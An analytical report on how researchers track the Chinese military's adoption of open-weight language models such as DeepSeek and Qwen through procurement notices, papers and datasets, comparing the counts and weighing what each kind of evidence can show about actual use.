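# Tracking military adoption of open-weight language models through public evidence

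## What open-weight models are and how an army's use of them becomes visible

An open-weight language model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, whatever its licence says. An armed force can install such a model on its own computers without asking the company that made it, and the company may never find out. Researchers who want to know which armies use these models therefore rely on purchasing documents, scientific papers, patents, company statements and occasionally recovered software. Their work is a kind of open-source intelligence (OSINT), where "open-source" refers to publicly available material rather than to open-source software.

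Governments and AI developers use this evidence to help answer two questions. The first is whether publishing a model's weights creates proliferation risk by helping armed forces or groups do harm beyond what they could already do with other tools. That extra harm is called the marginal risk. The second is whether, when and on what terms to publish weights. Evidence that a command post has relied on a chatbot for a year is much more useful for both questions than a general's speculation about chatbots in a journal, which is of little help, and most of the public evidence falls somewhere between the two.

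### Downloaded weights and hosted models

A language model converts text into numbers, puts those numbers through a long series of calculations, and produces a likely next piece of text. The weights are the values it uses in the calculations. A 2024 report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, described them as what the model has learned during training. They are stored as a file. For a model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, the file takes up about 140 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

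Many companies keep that file to themselves and sell access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* ranks models by how much access outsiders have. The least accessible are models that nobody outside the company can use. Next are models that people reach through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the company's servers. Then come models with downloadable weights, followed by models whose training data and code are public too. In everyday speech, "open source" covers the last two groups. When the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in late 2026, the People's Daily article *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) called the model open-source but explained that for AI the phrase mainly refers to open weights.

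For tracking use, the important difference between hosted and downloaded models is where they run. Each request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can see which account sent it and when, and can record its contents. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a 2026 paper on access to frontier models, a host can monitor and limit usage, detect anomalies, investigate abuse, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model. A downloaded copy runs on the user's machines and doesn't need to contact the developer, so the developer has none of these powers over it.

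*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) states that developers can no longer observe or trace a model's ultimate use after release. The statement has some authority because one of the two partners behind the framework is Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, a Chinese company whose GLM models the Chinese military has requested by name. Developers also cannot take back weights that others have downloaded. Sites that distribute weights count downloads, but the counts don't show which copies ended up on a military network, and one download can supply a whole army.

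A developer cannot see an army's use of its open-weight model when the army runs the model without outside help. But an army that rents the model from a cloud company leaves records with that company, and a developer that sells installation or support will know its customer.

### How an army adapts a model

Few armies would train a large language model from scratch. They can start with a base model, which is an existing model that a developer builds into a specialised one. NTIA noted that customising such a model typically takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a new one. The work has four steps, which are much the same in any country.

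The first step is to choose the base model. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) reports that in the early years many Chinese laboratories built on Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. ChatBIT, a military question-answering model that Chinese researchers described in 2024, was also built on Llama. Chinese buyers can now choose from strong domestic model families. A military request from May 2026 named four of them: DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models, according to *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), the Indian news agency IANS's account of a US congressional report.

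Downloading an open-weight model leaves no public trace. An army's choice becomes visible only if a researcher names the model in a paper or patent, or a buyer names it in a purchasing document, and even then the name can mislead. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* cites a Chinese military laboratory that in May 2025 wanted chips for work with "DeepSeek-70B". DeepSeek's best-known model of that size is a version of Llama that the company trained further on the outputs of its own R1 model. If the laboratory meant that one, the model was American in origin despite its Chinese name.

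Next the army adapts the model to its own material, mainly through fine-tuning or retrieval. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data. Engineers might collect several thousand questions with good answers and adjust the weights until the model's replies resemble the examples, which produces a new file of weights. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and instead uses software that splits the army's documents into passages and stores each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a soldier types a question, the software finds the passages closest in meaning and gives them to the model with the question, as material to answer from. Retrieval suits manuals and regulations, since a clerk can replace an outdated document in minutes. Fine-tuning is better for teaching a model a format, jargon or a particular task. Many systems use both methods.

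Researchers like to publish about fine-tuning because it yields test scores. Retrieval is closer to ordinary software work, and an outsider may see only the phrase "intelligent Q&A" in a request for bids. The documents and training data nearly always stay hidden.

A paper from PLA Unit 96941, an intelligence and cyber-warfare unit in Beijing, gives a rare view of this step. (The PLA, or People's Liberation Army, is the armed forces of China's ruling Communist Party.) The unit wanted help with sensitive military source code, but its researchers considered outside models unsuitable for classified information. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026), which draws on a Reuters investigation, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write summaries of software code, then trained a Chinese model on the summaries to run entirely inside military networks.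 Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. OpenAI offered GPT-3.5 only as a hosted model, so a provider could in principle have logged the requests for summaries, but no provider could have logged the later work with the Chinese model.

The third step is installation on a network isolated from the internet. Somebody carries the file in on a drive and loads it onto servers with enough memory. At this step, the hardware is the most likely evidence of an army's use of a model. Nvidia's H100 chip commonly has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the 140-gigabyte model needs two of them, or only one if engineers store each weight less precisely. The laboratory that wanted to use DeepSeek-70B asked for sixteen, far more than a few people would need to ask it questions. That many chips could be for training, heavy simulation or a large number of users, but we can't tell which from the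 request alone.

Larger open-weight models leave more evidence of their use. Tse and colleagues observe that the largest ones require substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, so an army that wants one will probably have to buy equipment. A small model can run on a laptop the army already owns. Once either kind is installed, users' questions and the model's answers stay inside the army's network.

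The last part is the application, which soldiers use directly. It includes a screen to type into, rules about who may see what, and links to databases, maps or sensors. McFaul and Bresnick report that a PLA unit asked in August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system that would translate, extract key information, answer questions, draft documents and analyse flight paths. Applications usually involve contractors, who leave evidence in award announcements, product pages and annual reports. If somebody captures or copies the software, its files may identify the base model.

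Developers who build on an open-weight model may not disclose which one they used. In a joint report with the House select committee on China, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned that a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any mention of its origin. The committees were referring to American companies, but a military contractor can do the same.

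### The Chinese institutions

Most of the published work on this subject concerns the PLA, partly because of American interest and partly because the PLA publishes a surprising amount about what it wants to buy. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related requests for proposal (RFPs), documents in which a buyer describes what it wants and invites bids. Like McFaul and Bresnick's article, the study comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. It suggests that the PLA publishes these requests partly to reach companies that have never worked for the military. The attention to China thus reflects where documents are available, and is poor evidence that other armies use these models less.

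Two of the PLA's research bodies come up repeatedly. The Academy of Military Science (some writers say "Sciences") is the PLA's leading research institute and works on both doctrine and technology. The National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) trains officers and engineers and publishes heavily on computing. AsiaOne reports that NUDT researchers shrank an image-processing model to fit on drones, and that Academy researchers ran a target-recognition model on tactical hardware in simulated operations at sea. Neither appears to have been a language model, and both projects were research. An author's military affiliation shows that someone in the PLA worked on a problem, but not that a combat unit received the result.

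The state arms firms sell to the PLA but are not part of it. They include China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), which makes radars and command systems; China Aerospace Science and Technology Corporation, which makes missiles and space systems; NORINCO, which makes land weapons; and Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), which makes aircraft. The "Seven Sons of National Defense" are also outside the PLA. They are seven universities that have deep ties to the arms industry and answer to a civilian ministry. If an AVIC design institute uses a model, an arms manufacturer has adopted it, but the air force may not have. Press accounts often fail to distinguish the two.

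Military-civil fusion is the policy that ties these bodies to the rest of the economy. President Hu Jintao introduced it in 2007 and Xi Jinping made it central to defence policy. It is meant to give the PLA access to civilian technology and let more civilian suppliers compete for military contracts. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) notes that Beijing now uses the term less in public, though the aims seem unchanged. The paper examines 338 organisations that had each won at least two AI-related PLA contracts in 2023 and 2024. Close to three-quarters were companies that declared no state ownership, but the paper could not determine whether the policy had caused this.

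The PLA can use a Chinese company's open-weight model without working with the company, so the PLA's wanting a model doesn't prove cooperation, even under China's policy of military-civil fusion. Airbnb told congressional investigators that it ran customised Qwen models for customer support, and IANS reports that Airbnb had neither paid a Chinese developer nor signed an agreement with one. A PLA unit can download Qwen on the same terms. Proving cooperation requires other evidence, such as a contract or a record of meetings.

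### Seven stages of adoption

"Adoption" can mean anything from a journal article to a change in the course of a war. It helps to split it into seven stages and ask for separate evidence of each. The table uses an invented example in which an army's signals school wants radar technicians to find faults faster.

| Stage | What happens in the example | Evidence that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Interest | Two instructors argue in the school's journal that a language model could help technicians search repair manuals. | An article, speech or plan from inside the force |
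| Design | Nine months later they publish a prototype: an open-weight model, fine-tuned on 6,000 repair reports and tested on 200 questions. | A paper or patent that describes the base model and the system |
| Request | The army invites bids for a "maintenance assistant" that works without internet access. | An RFP from a military buyer |
| Contract | A software company wins the job and has four months to finish it. | An award notice or signed contract |
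| Delivery | The company installs two servers at a radar regiment, and an officer signs for them. | An acceptance record or proof of final payment |
| Routine use | A year on, technicians at eleven regiments consult the assistant most working days. | Usage logs over months, or consistent accounts from several users; manuals and support renewals help |
| Military effect | The army finds that these regiments repair radars faster than similar ones without the assistant. | Performance figures with a fair comparison |

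The project could have failed at any point. The bids might have been too high, or the technicians might have stopped using the assistant after a week. Outsiders would seldom hear about it, because armies announce purchases far more readily than failures. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot tell from the RFPs they studied whether the proposals led to working systems that the PLA adopted. They take the small budgets and deadlines of three to six months to suggest that many of the projects were experiments.

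An army can also skip stages or hide them. A technician can put a small model on an office laptop and use it with no earlier paper, request or contract, and an army can buy through classified channels. So the presence or absence of a published notice is weak evidence of whether anyone uses a model.

Writers on the subject do not always distinguish between requesting a model and using it. McFaul and Bresnick write that their findings show the PLA "deploying" commercial models, yet the documents they describe are mostly requests, and they caution that such documents cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. Cheung and Lau (2025), in *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, document a later stage, identifying companies that won PLA contracts for DeepSeek-based tools. Their clearest named case of someone using the model is a senior engineer at AVIC's Shenyang aircraft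 design institute, who said publicly that his team was working with DeepSeek on aeronautical research. He was in a position to know, but he works for an arms manufacturer, and his statement does not indicate how often the team used the model or whether it improved any aircraft.

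## How Chinese military procurement notices are collected and counted

Much of what outsiders know about the PLA's interest in open-weight models comes from procurement notices that the PLA posted online. Researchers and reporters who searched those notices for DeepSeek in 2025 found anywhere from a dozen tenders to more than 150 references, and CSET's collection contains more than 9,000 AI-related requests. The figures differ mainly because each group searched different documents and counted different things.

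### Why the PLA publishes notices

The PLA opened a website for its purchases of supplies in 2005, which was meant to connect suppliers with military buyers (Ma, 2005, *Military opens material procurement website*). A website for weapons followed on 4 January 2015. It carried the PLA's armament needs, procurement notices and lists of companies, with new purchasing information due on the first working day of every January and July, according to IBTimes UK's *China launches military procurement website to make defence operations more transparent*. The General Armament Department, which ran the site, wanted to "break procurement barriers" and increase competition, according to DefenseMirror's *China Unveils Military Weapon Procurement Website*, and private firms could register. The PLA's arms procurement wing later posted more than 2,000 research and development projects, worth an estimated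 6 billion yuan (about $870 million), and invited private companies to send proposals, Zhou reported in the South China Morning Post.

The AI requests belong to the same effort. Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA increasingly looks to commercial firms because China's state arms conglomerates have struggled to develop the technologies it now wants. Some of the requests are probably so detailed because a software company that has never worked for the military won't otherwise know what the military needs, and a vague notice would attract useless bids.

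Companies have their own reasons to respond to public notices. McFaul and colleagues note that completing a public contract can give a firm access to sole-source and invitation-only work that the PLA does not advertise. Registered military suppliers also receive subsidies and gain a better reputation. The contract in a public notice may therefore lead to later orders that outsiders never see.

Many of the requests that Probasco and colleagues read require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which is a barrier for newcomers. The researchers reason that the rule cannot be universal, because the PLA requests models from DeepSeek, which was founded in 2023. This doesn't quite follow for an open-weight model, because an established software company that meets the rule can download DeepSeek's weights, build a product around them and bid in its own name.

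The PLA also worries about revealing sensitive information. In 2023 its equipment department ordered investigations into problems that included "leaking information" on projects, according to the South China Morning Post's *China’s military disqualifies procurement company for ‘serious risks’ of leaked secrets*. How much the PLA publishes online depends on how it weighs this risk against its wish for more bidders, so the number of public notices can change even when the PLA is buying just as much as before. Classified purchases do not appear in any of the public datasets.

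### From notices to a dataset

One purchase can produce several notices. A buyer may disclose its intent to buy, publish a tender or ask for quotations, and then announce who won. If it sees only one suitable supplier, it can publish a sole-source announcement. Probasco and colleagues use "RFP" to cover intent disclosures, procurement announcements, requests for quotations and open tenders, so a single project could add two or three documents to their total. McFaul and colleagues used winning-bid and sole-source announcements for their separate study of suppliers. Neither study's appendix describes merging notices about the same project.

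Repeat notices for the same project are hard to spot. McFaul and Bresnick cite a March 2025 notice for a military cyber range, a practice ground for attacking and defending computers, with DeepSeek and functions called "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration". Congressional investigators, as reported by IANS, cite a 10 July notice for a DeepSeek-equipped cyber range that uses the same two phrases. The published accounts don't show whether these were two purchases or one project that the buyer had to advertise again.

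Researchers collected these documents well before language models became popular. C4ADS's *Open Arms* (2019) used 8,430 military procurement announcements, along with import and investment records, to map China's defence industry. For its 2021 report *Harnessed Lightning*, CSET gathered more than 66,000 records that PLA units and state-owned arms firms had published in 2020, and found 343 AI-related equipment contracts among them. It estimated that about 1.9 percent of the public PLA contracts awarded between April and November 2020 involved AI or autonomy. For a 2023 report on how the PLA buys open-source intelligence, the American threat-intelligence company Recorded Future built a dataset from PLA and arms-industry records.

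A program visits the procurement sites at intervals and saves a copy of each notice, because the original may not stay online. It also records the date and the buyer's name, if the notice gives one. Researchers then filter, translate and read the notices. Most of the differences between studies arise in the filtering.

### CSET's 9,000 requests

Probasco and colleagues' February 2026 study is the largest recent effort with public methods. It covers AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024.

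To find the notices, CSET reused a procedure that McFaul and colleagues had developed for award notices and described in their appendix. It begins with a long list of Chinese terms, such as "neural network", "large model", "face recognition" and "unmanned". Any notice that contains at least one of these terms becomes a candidate and then goes through two separate tests.

One test uses only the project's title. The researchers wrote one list of terms that mark a title as AI-related and another of terms that mark it as unrelated. The AI list is broad and includes "data", "software" and "server". The other includes "hospital", "canteen", "maintenance" and "smart classroom". This second list is needed because Chinese technical words are often ambiguous. The word for "cluster" can refer to linked computers, a swarm of drones or a type of radio network, so "cluster communication" is on the list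 of unrelated terms.

For the other test, the researchers gave the notice to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, a small language model from 2025, with a standard instruction to judge whether the purchase met their definition of AI-related. If the two tests gave the same result, CSET accepted it; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided.

This is a sensible way to sort many documents, but it misses errors that both tests make. People review only the notices on which the tests disagree, so a notice for an ordinary office server enters the dataset unread if its title contains "server" and the model mistakes the server for AI equipment. Notices without any of the initial keywords are excluded before either test. Neither study reports an error rate for the sorting or the number of cases in which the two tests disagreed. McFaul and colleagues describe their use of language models to extract data as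 accurate and say that they checked a subset by hand, but they don't report the size of the subset or how many errors they found. The actual share of wrong classifications is unknown, but if it were 5 percent, the dataset would contain about 450 notices that don't belong there.

CSET's definition matters more than the errors. It leaves out medical systems and includes any purchase that "may involve" AI-enabled systems, hardware that could support them, or the collection, processing or labelling of data. The 9,000 requests therefore include virtual-reality platforms, robots and data-management systems as well as language models. Probasco and colleagues do not say how many concerned language models, let alone open-weight ones, so the total is of little use for tracking the adoption of open-weight models. In April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick announced a forthcoming CSET study of the PLA's language-model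 purchases, based on about three years of documents.

After the sorting, GPT-4.1-mini translated the notices into English and extracted details of each project. Probasco and colleagues then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese text. They kept notices about command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They left for later papers most requests for robots, vehicles, chips and satellites, and for AI in engineering, education and training. They concluded that the PLA is experimenting with AI in every domain of warfare, with a particular interest in decision support and in finding American ships and submarines. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

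The researchers chose not to count the requests by military task or AI technique. They explain that totals could mislead because some notices had too little detail to classify and others covered several tasks at once. They mention only where requests seemed to concentrate. This was wise, because a bar chart would have hidden their decisions about which notices to include. In the cyber operations category, for example, most of the notices on running and maintaining networks asked for large-scale data analysis without mentioning any AI technique, and the researchers admit that they leaned towards including doubtful cases.

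Probasco and colleagues quote many requests but cite none of them, because the documents are sensitive and no longer online, so outsiders can't repeat their analysis. They invite readers with questions to get in touch. For the older material, CSET published *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*, which contains all 343 contract notices from 2020 for anyone to download and recount. Withholding the newer sources may well be reasonable, since publishing them could encourage the PLA to hide more, but readers have to take the selection and the quotations on trust.

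The study contains no finding on adoption, and comparing it with the other CSET dataset doesn't supply one. That dataset, from McFaul and colleagues, has 2,857 AI-related award notices from the same two years, about a third of the number of requests. This doesn't show that a third of requests led to a contract, because the requests may include several notices for one project, the PLA need not publish every award, and the award dataset is missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023.

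### Recorded Future's funnel

In *Artificial Eyes*, written for Recorded Future, Haver (2025) examined the narrower question of whether the PLA and China's arms industry had bought generative AI (models that produce text, images or other content) for intelligence work. Haver's team started with procurement records from both and found hundreds of likely references to generative AI, most from late 2023 onwards.

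Chinese buyers often write "large model", which can refer to non-generative systems, so the team counted a notice only if something else in it showed that the model was generative. This made the count lower than it would have been using the phrase alone.

From this material, the team judged that three projects were likely attempts to acquire generative AI for intelligence purposes and that another fifteen were plausible attempts. Those fifteen involved large models for tasks such as battlefield information or early warning, but the documents contained too little detail about the model, the data or the use for a firmer judgment.

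Even the three likely cases include no confirmed purchase by a PLA intelligence unit. One buyer was unidentified and could have been a PLA unit or an arms firm. Another, which wanted early warning of infectious diseases, was "likely" a PLA entity. The third was a research institute of the state shipbuilding corporation. Haver reports bidding results only for the disease-warning project, so by the stages set out earlier, that project came close to a contract and the other two were requests.

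The report's best-known number comes from a separate search, in which Haver's team had found more than 150 references to DeepSeek in PLA and arms-industry procurement documents as of late May 2025. Haver points out that several references could come from the same document, so the number of documents was lower, and the number of projects may have been lower still. For example, if a buyer names DeepSeek in a tender's title, twice in its technical annex, and again when announcing the winner, that one project could produce as many as four references, depending on how the search works.

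Two of Haver's three likely cases of purchases for intelligence date from 2024, before the first DeepSeek document in the collection, so the three are not a subset of the 150 DeepSeek references. Haver says the records do not show whether the PLA was using DeepSeek for intelligence, but judges from a contractor's claim that it probably was. The report also says that the PLA "very likely rapidly adopted" DeepSeek's models in early 2025, but the notices show only that many buyers had started asking for them. Recorded Future keeps the source documents private, so nobody else can work out how many separate projects the 150 references represent.

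### Why the totals don't match

Two more counts appeared in October 2025. Cheung and Lau, writing for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, reported that dozens of distinct documents on the PLA's procurement platform had called for DeepSeek-based tools over the previous six months. They acknowledged that notices for military AI were a small share of the roughly 25,000 the platform posts every day. Reuters saw a dozen tenders from PLA entities that year that indicated use of DeepSeek models, and one that referred to Alibaba's Qwen.

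The Reuters figure is only a partial check on Jamestown's. Jamestown gave Reuters its report before publication, and Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Jamestown had seen. According to Reuters, Cheung had analysed several hundred tenders. If the platform posts 25,000 notices a day, it would have posted about 4.5 million in six months, so he must have worked from a small selection. Neither publication explains how he chose the tenders, and one can't calculate DeepSeek's share of PLA purchasing from them.

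Counts depend heavily on the search terms, as two commercial datasets show. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) draws on more than 850,000 PLA procurement records since 2020. It flagged 1,617 tenders that matched two keywords, *zhineng* and *zhihui*, which it translates as "smart" and "intelligence". Chinese officials apply those words to many things, including the smart classrooms on CSET's list of unrelated terms. The search would also have missed a request that mentioned only a "large model" or DeepSeek. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts by product name. Among more than 3,800 military and government records from 2019 to 2025, over 540 name a specific AI chip, and Nvidia's A100 appears in 177. A product name is much less ambiguous than "smart", but a record doesn't prove that the chips were delivered,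 and WireScreen's findings include failed tenders.

| Source | Documents searched | What the source counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probasco and colleagues | PLA requests, 2023–2024 | Requests related to AI in a broad sense | More than 9,000 |
| McFaul and colleagues | PLA award notices, 2023–2024 | Awards related to AI in a broad sense | 2,857 |
| Datenna | More than 850,000 PLA records since 2020 | Tenders matching two keywords | 1,617 |
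| WireScreen | More than 3,800 military and government records, 2019–2025 | Records naming a specific AI chip | More than 540 |
| Haver | PLA and arms-industry records, to late May 2025 | References to DeepSeek, including repeats | More than 150 |
| Cheung and Lau | PLA procurement platform, six months of 2025 | Distinct documents calling for DeepSeek-based tools | Dozens |
| Reuters | Tenders from PLA entities, 2025 | Tenders indicating use of DeepSeek | A dozen |

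Some of the gaps between these counts reflect differences in what was counted and when. Haver included the arms industry and counted references, while Cheung and Lau counted distinct documents on a PLA platform and Reuters counted tenders from PLA entities. Haver's DeepSeek documents run from February to late May 2025, and Cheung and Lau's six months began around late April, so the two collections overlap by only about a month. CSET's count, which is in the thousands, covers a far wider category, mostly from before DeepSeek became famous.

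Other differences between the counts remain unexplained. At 25,000 notices a day, the PLA's platform would match Datenna's entire collection, which covers more than five years, in 34 days. CSET's 66,000 records for 2020 average about 180 a day. The 25,000 figure may include food, building work and every correction to an earlier notice, or the datasets may hold only a small part of what the PLA publishes. Cheung and Lau do not say where the figure comes from, and Datenna doesn't explain in its summary how complete its collection is. If the datasets are that incomplete, the DeepSeek counts may be low because researchers missed most of the notices.

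The sources also conflict on dates. Haver's earliest procurement document mentioning DeepSeek is from February 2025, but Probasco and colleagues, whose dataset ends in December 2024, write that the requests include some for DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek had released models before then, so CSET may have found early requests that Recorded Future missed, or the CSET authors may have had later notices in mind. Only the documents could show which is right, and neither group has published them.

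Researchers cannot reconcile the totals from these sources. They would need a shared list of notices with dates, buyers and project numbers to remove repeats and see which documents each group had missed. Multiplying one study's percentage by another's total would be worse than leaving the question open. CSET found that 1.9 percent of contracts for 2020 were AI-related, while Datenna's flagged tenders make up about 0.2 percent of its records, and both figures could be correct for the material they cover.

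### What a count can measure

A count is most useful when one group applies the same search to the same sources over time. Haver's DeepSeek search does this reasonably well. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. The first procurement document in Haver's collection appeared in February, and most of the others appeared in March, April and May. DeepSeek came up in the collection much more often than Zhipu's ChatGLM or Alibaba's Qwen. Repeated references inflate the total, but they are unlikely to explain the rise from zero. Reuters found the same imbalance between DeepSeek and Qwen in its smaller set, which is modest support because the two sets may share documents. Still, it seems safe to say that military buyers began naming DeepSeek within weeks of R1's release and for a time named it more often than its rivals.

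McFaul and colleagues found 1,039 AI-related award notices from May to December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. They report a 16 percent increase, although the increase between their two counts is 20 percent. They compared only those months because contracts from early 2023 were missing, and including that period would have exaggerated the growth. The rise could have occurred because the military bought more AI, published more of its notices, or had more officials using fashionable terms in notice titles.

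Counting the notices that name a model can also become a less reliable measure of its use as the technology spreads. A buyer in March 2025 had good reason to specify DeepSeek because it was new and widely discussed. Two years later, the same buyer might ask for "a domestic large model" and let the contractor choose. The count for DeepSeek would then fall even if the army used it more. Adding up the counts for each model would also overstate the number of purchases, because a single request can list several model families as options, as one did in May 2026.

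The number of notices is not the number of systems in use, because tenders can fail and open-weight models can be downloaded without a notice. The 2,090 AI-related awards for which McFaul and colleagues had a price averaged about $256,000, but the systems vary enormously in size, and a contract for one laboratory server and a contract for software on every desk in a headquarters each count once.

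## What the Chinese notices ask for

Counting notices can show that Chinese military buyers quickly began naming DeepSeek, but only the text of a notice shows what they wanted the model for, and few of those texts are public. McFaul and Bresnick describe five notices that name open-weight model families. IANS's account of the House committees' November 2026 report describes another five. The CSET study of language-model purchases that McFaul and Bresnick announced in April 2026 should add many more, but CSET does not appear to have published it by early December.

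| Date | Buyer | Models named | Purpose | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Not identified | GLM | Use on a military office network | IANS |
| March 2025 | A military unit in Anhui Province | DeepSeek "and other large models" | Cyber range | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | A PLA research laboratory | DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B | Electromagnetic and infrared modelling, on sixteen H100 chips | McFaul and Bresnick |
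| August 2025 | A PLA unit | DeepSeek | Translation, document work, analysis of flight paths and images | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | Not identified | DeepSeek | Command of an unmanned "cluster" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| Not given | Not identified | DeepSeek | "Psychological attack" and propaganda | McFaul and Bresnick |
| January 2026 | Not identified | DeepSeek and Qwen | Servers for a command information system | IANS |
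| May, probably 2026 | Not identified | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and MiniMax | Developing software and AI agents | IANS |
| 2 July, probably 2026 | Not identified | DeepSeek or Qwen | Medical records and clinical decisions | IANS |
| 10 July, probably 2026 | Not identified | DeepSeek | Cyber range | IANS |

IANS gives no year for the May and July notices, which in an article from November 2026 normally means the same year.

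Neither account gives a winner, a price or a deadline for any of the ten. Nine of them therefore prove only that a buyer made a request, not that adoption went any further. The May document comes from an earlier stage. It is a request for comments, which buyers use to show suppliers a planned purchase and hear their views before inviting bids.

### Office work, medicine and teaching

In October 2024, three months before DeepSeek released R1, a military buyer wanted Zhipu's GLM models on an office network where it could adapt them for local use. IANS doesn't say what the office did, which could have been anything from drafting letters to searching regulations. It's also unclear whether the buyer wanted an open-weight model, because Zhipu had published the weights of only some GLM models by then, and a company can install a closed model on a customer's network under licence.

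In August 2025, a PLA unit wanted a DeepSeek-based system with six functions. Four were office tasks, such as translating and drafting documents, that a language model can do with little extra work. The other two were "flight path analysis, and image comparison analysis". DeepSeek's main models at the time, V3 and R1, accepted only text, so a contractor would have needed other software to compare the images and probably to process the flight data. DeepSeek might only have written up the results. We don't know whose flights the unit had in mind. An intelligence unit might use such a system to follow foreign aircraft, while an air base might use it to check its own. Still, this request is the closest of the ten to intelligence analysis.

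The buyer in the 2 July notice, presumably a hospital or medical service, wanted DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records, check their quality and assist with clinical decisions. The model had to run locally, but patient privacy is enough to explain that without assuming military secrecy. CSET's collection excludes medical systems, so it would have omitted this notice even if the dates had matched. The best-known dataset may therefore be missing some of the PLA's most practical uses of open-weight models.

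All of these descriptions are second-hand. NUDT's *某分析课程群人智协同教学系统开发服务采购项目* (2026), a request for quotations from June 2026, is available in full. The university wanted an AI teaching system for a group of courses in an unspecified kind of "analysis". The several hundred requirements cover software to answer students' questions, mark their work, and help teachers prepare lessons and write test questions. The core of the system is retrieval from textbooks, lecture notes and papers that teachers upload.

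The document mentions "the large model" without naming one. Students had to be able to reach the system through WeChat, and it had to search the web, so it could not run on an isolated network. The university and the supplier would negotiate any later local installation separately. A supplier could apparently meet the whole specification with a hosted model. A search for model names would miss this notice, and it might be wrong to count it as open-weight adoption on the assumption that every language model the PLA buys is open-weight.

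### Command systems, unmanned vehicles and propaganda

The January 2026 notice concerned servers for an "intelligent command information system". A command information system can be any network that carries orders, reports and map data between headquarters, so this one may not be meant to help commanders make battle decisions. According to IANS, the servers had to support development work with both Qwen and DeepSeek. The buyer was therefore equipping developers, and may not yet have chosen between the models. The notice is decent evidence that a military organisation planned to put a language model into a command system, but not that any commander has consulted one.

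McFaul and Bresnick also describe an undated request that is harder to interpret, for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command an "unmanned [vehicle] cluster." They added the word "vehicle," so the machines could be aircraft, boats or ground robots. They suggest that such systems could help coordinate drone swarms. If so, DeepSeek would probably turn an officer's typed order into a list of tasks, and conventional software would do the steering, since a large language model is too slow and unreliable to keep twenty drones from colliding. The published description doesn't make clear which of these jobs the buyer had in mind for DeepSeek.

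Most military interest in AI for drones concerns software other than language models. Two dozen tenders and patents in a Reuters investigation, carried by the Taipei Times (2025), showed attempts to make drones recognise targets, track them and fly in formation with little human help. That work depends mainly on image recognition and control software. Reuters also described a November 2024 tender for robot dogs that would scout together and clear explosives, but it could not find out whether anyone had fulfilled it. Even a detailed and widely reported tender may not show outsiders whether the military received what it requested.

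In another undated notice, a buyer sought a DeepSeek model for use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems. McFaul and Bresnick connect this with what the PLA calls cognitive domain operations, which aim to influence how an adversary thinks and makes decisions. They add that language models could be especially useful for such work. The technology news site The Decoder, summarising a Foreign Affairs article by McFaul, Bresnick and Probasco, reports that PLA documents show the military experimenting with deepfake tools.

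This is one of the more alarming notices and one of the worst documented. McFaul and Bresnick quote two words of it and don't say what the model was supposed to produce. The output might have been messages for foreign soldiers, or practice material for Chinese soldiers learning to resist such messages. The wording favours the first reading. Without the rest of the document, nobody outside CSET can check how large a part DeepSeek had in the project.

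### The cyber range notices

The March 2025 notice came from a military unit in Anhui Province, which called its cyber range a "Cybersecurity Professional Capability Generation Support System". According to McFaul and Bresnick, the range had to "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models". The House committees' notice of 10 July also specified DeepSeek, and both notices asked for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

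The two notices share phrases and a model, but they may not belong to the same tender. The July notice is probably from 2026, sixteen months after the March one, which is a long time to spend on one tender. The unit might have come back for an upgrade or a second phase. If both notices are from 2025, they could easily be for the same project. The buyer might have published its intention in March and the full tender in July, or advertised again because the first attempt attracted too few bids.

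Two buyers could also have arrived at the same words independently. Military units often need help to write a technical specification, and the obvious source is a supplier's product literature. For many of the requirements in the NUDT document, bidders must submit screenshots of the function working on their platform, so whoever wrote the specification evidently had existing products in mind. If a company that sells cyber ranges calls two of its features "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", those phrases could appear in notices from customers all over China.

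The difference between "DeepSeek and other large models" in March and plain "DeepSeek" in July is weak evidence of what the notices ask for, since IANS was summarising a summary. Translation can also turn two different Chinese phrases into the same English one, and the accounts don't give the originals.

The material CSET and the committees have published doesn't show whether this is one project or two, but the documents themselves probably do. NUDT's request has a project number that begins with the year, and if the cyber range notices have such numbers, comparing them would be quick. The buyers' names would help nearly as much. Searching for the two phrases in cyber range notices from before DeepSeek was popular would show whether they are standard vocabulary.

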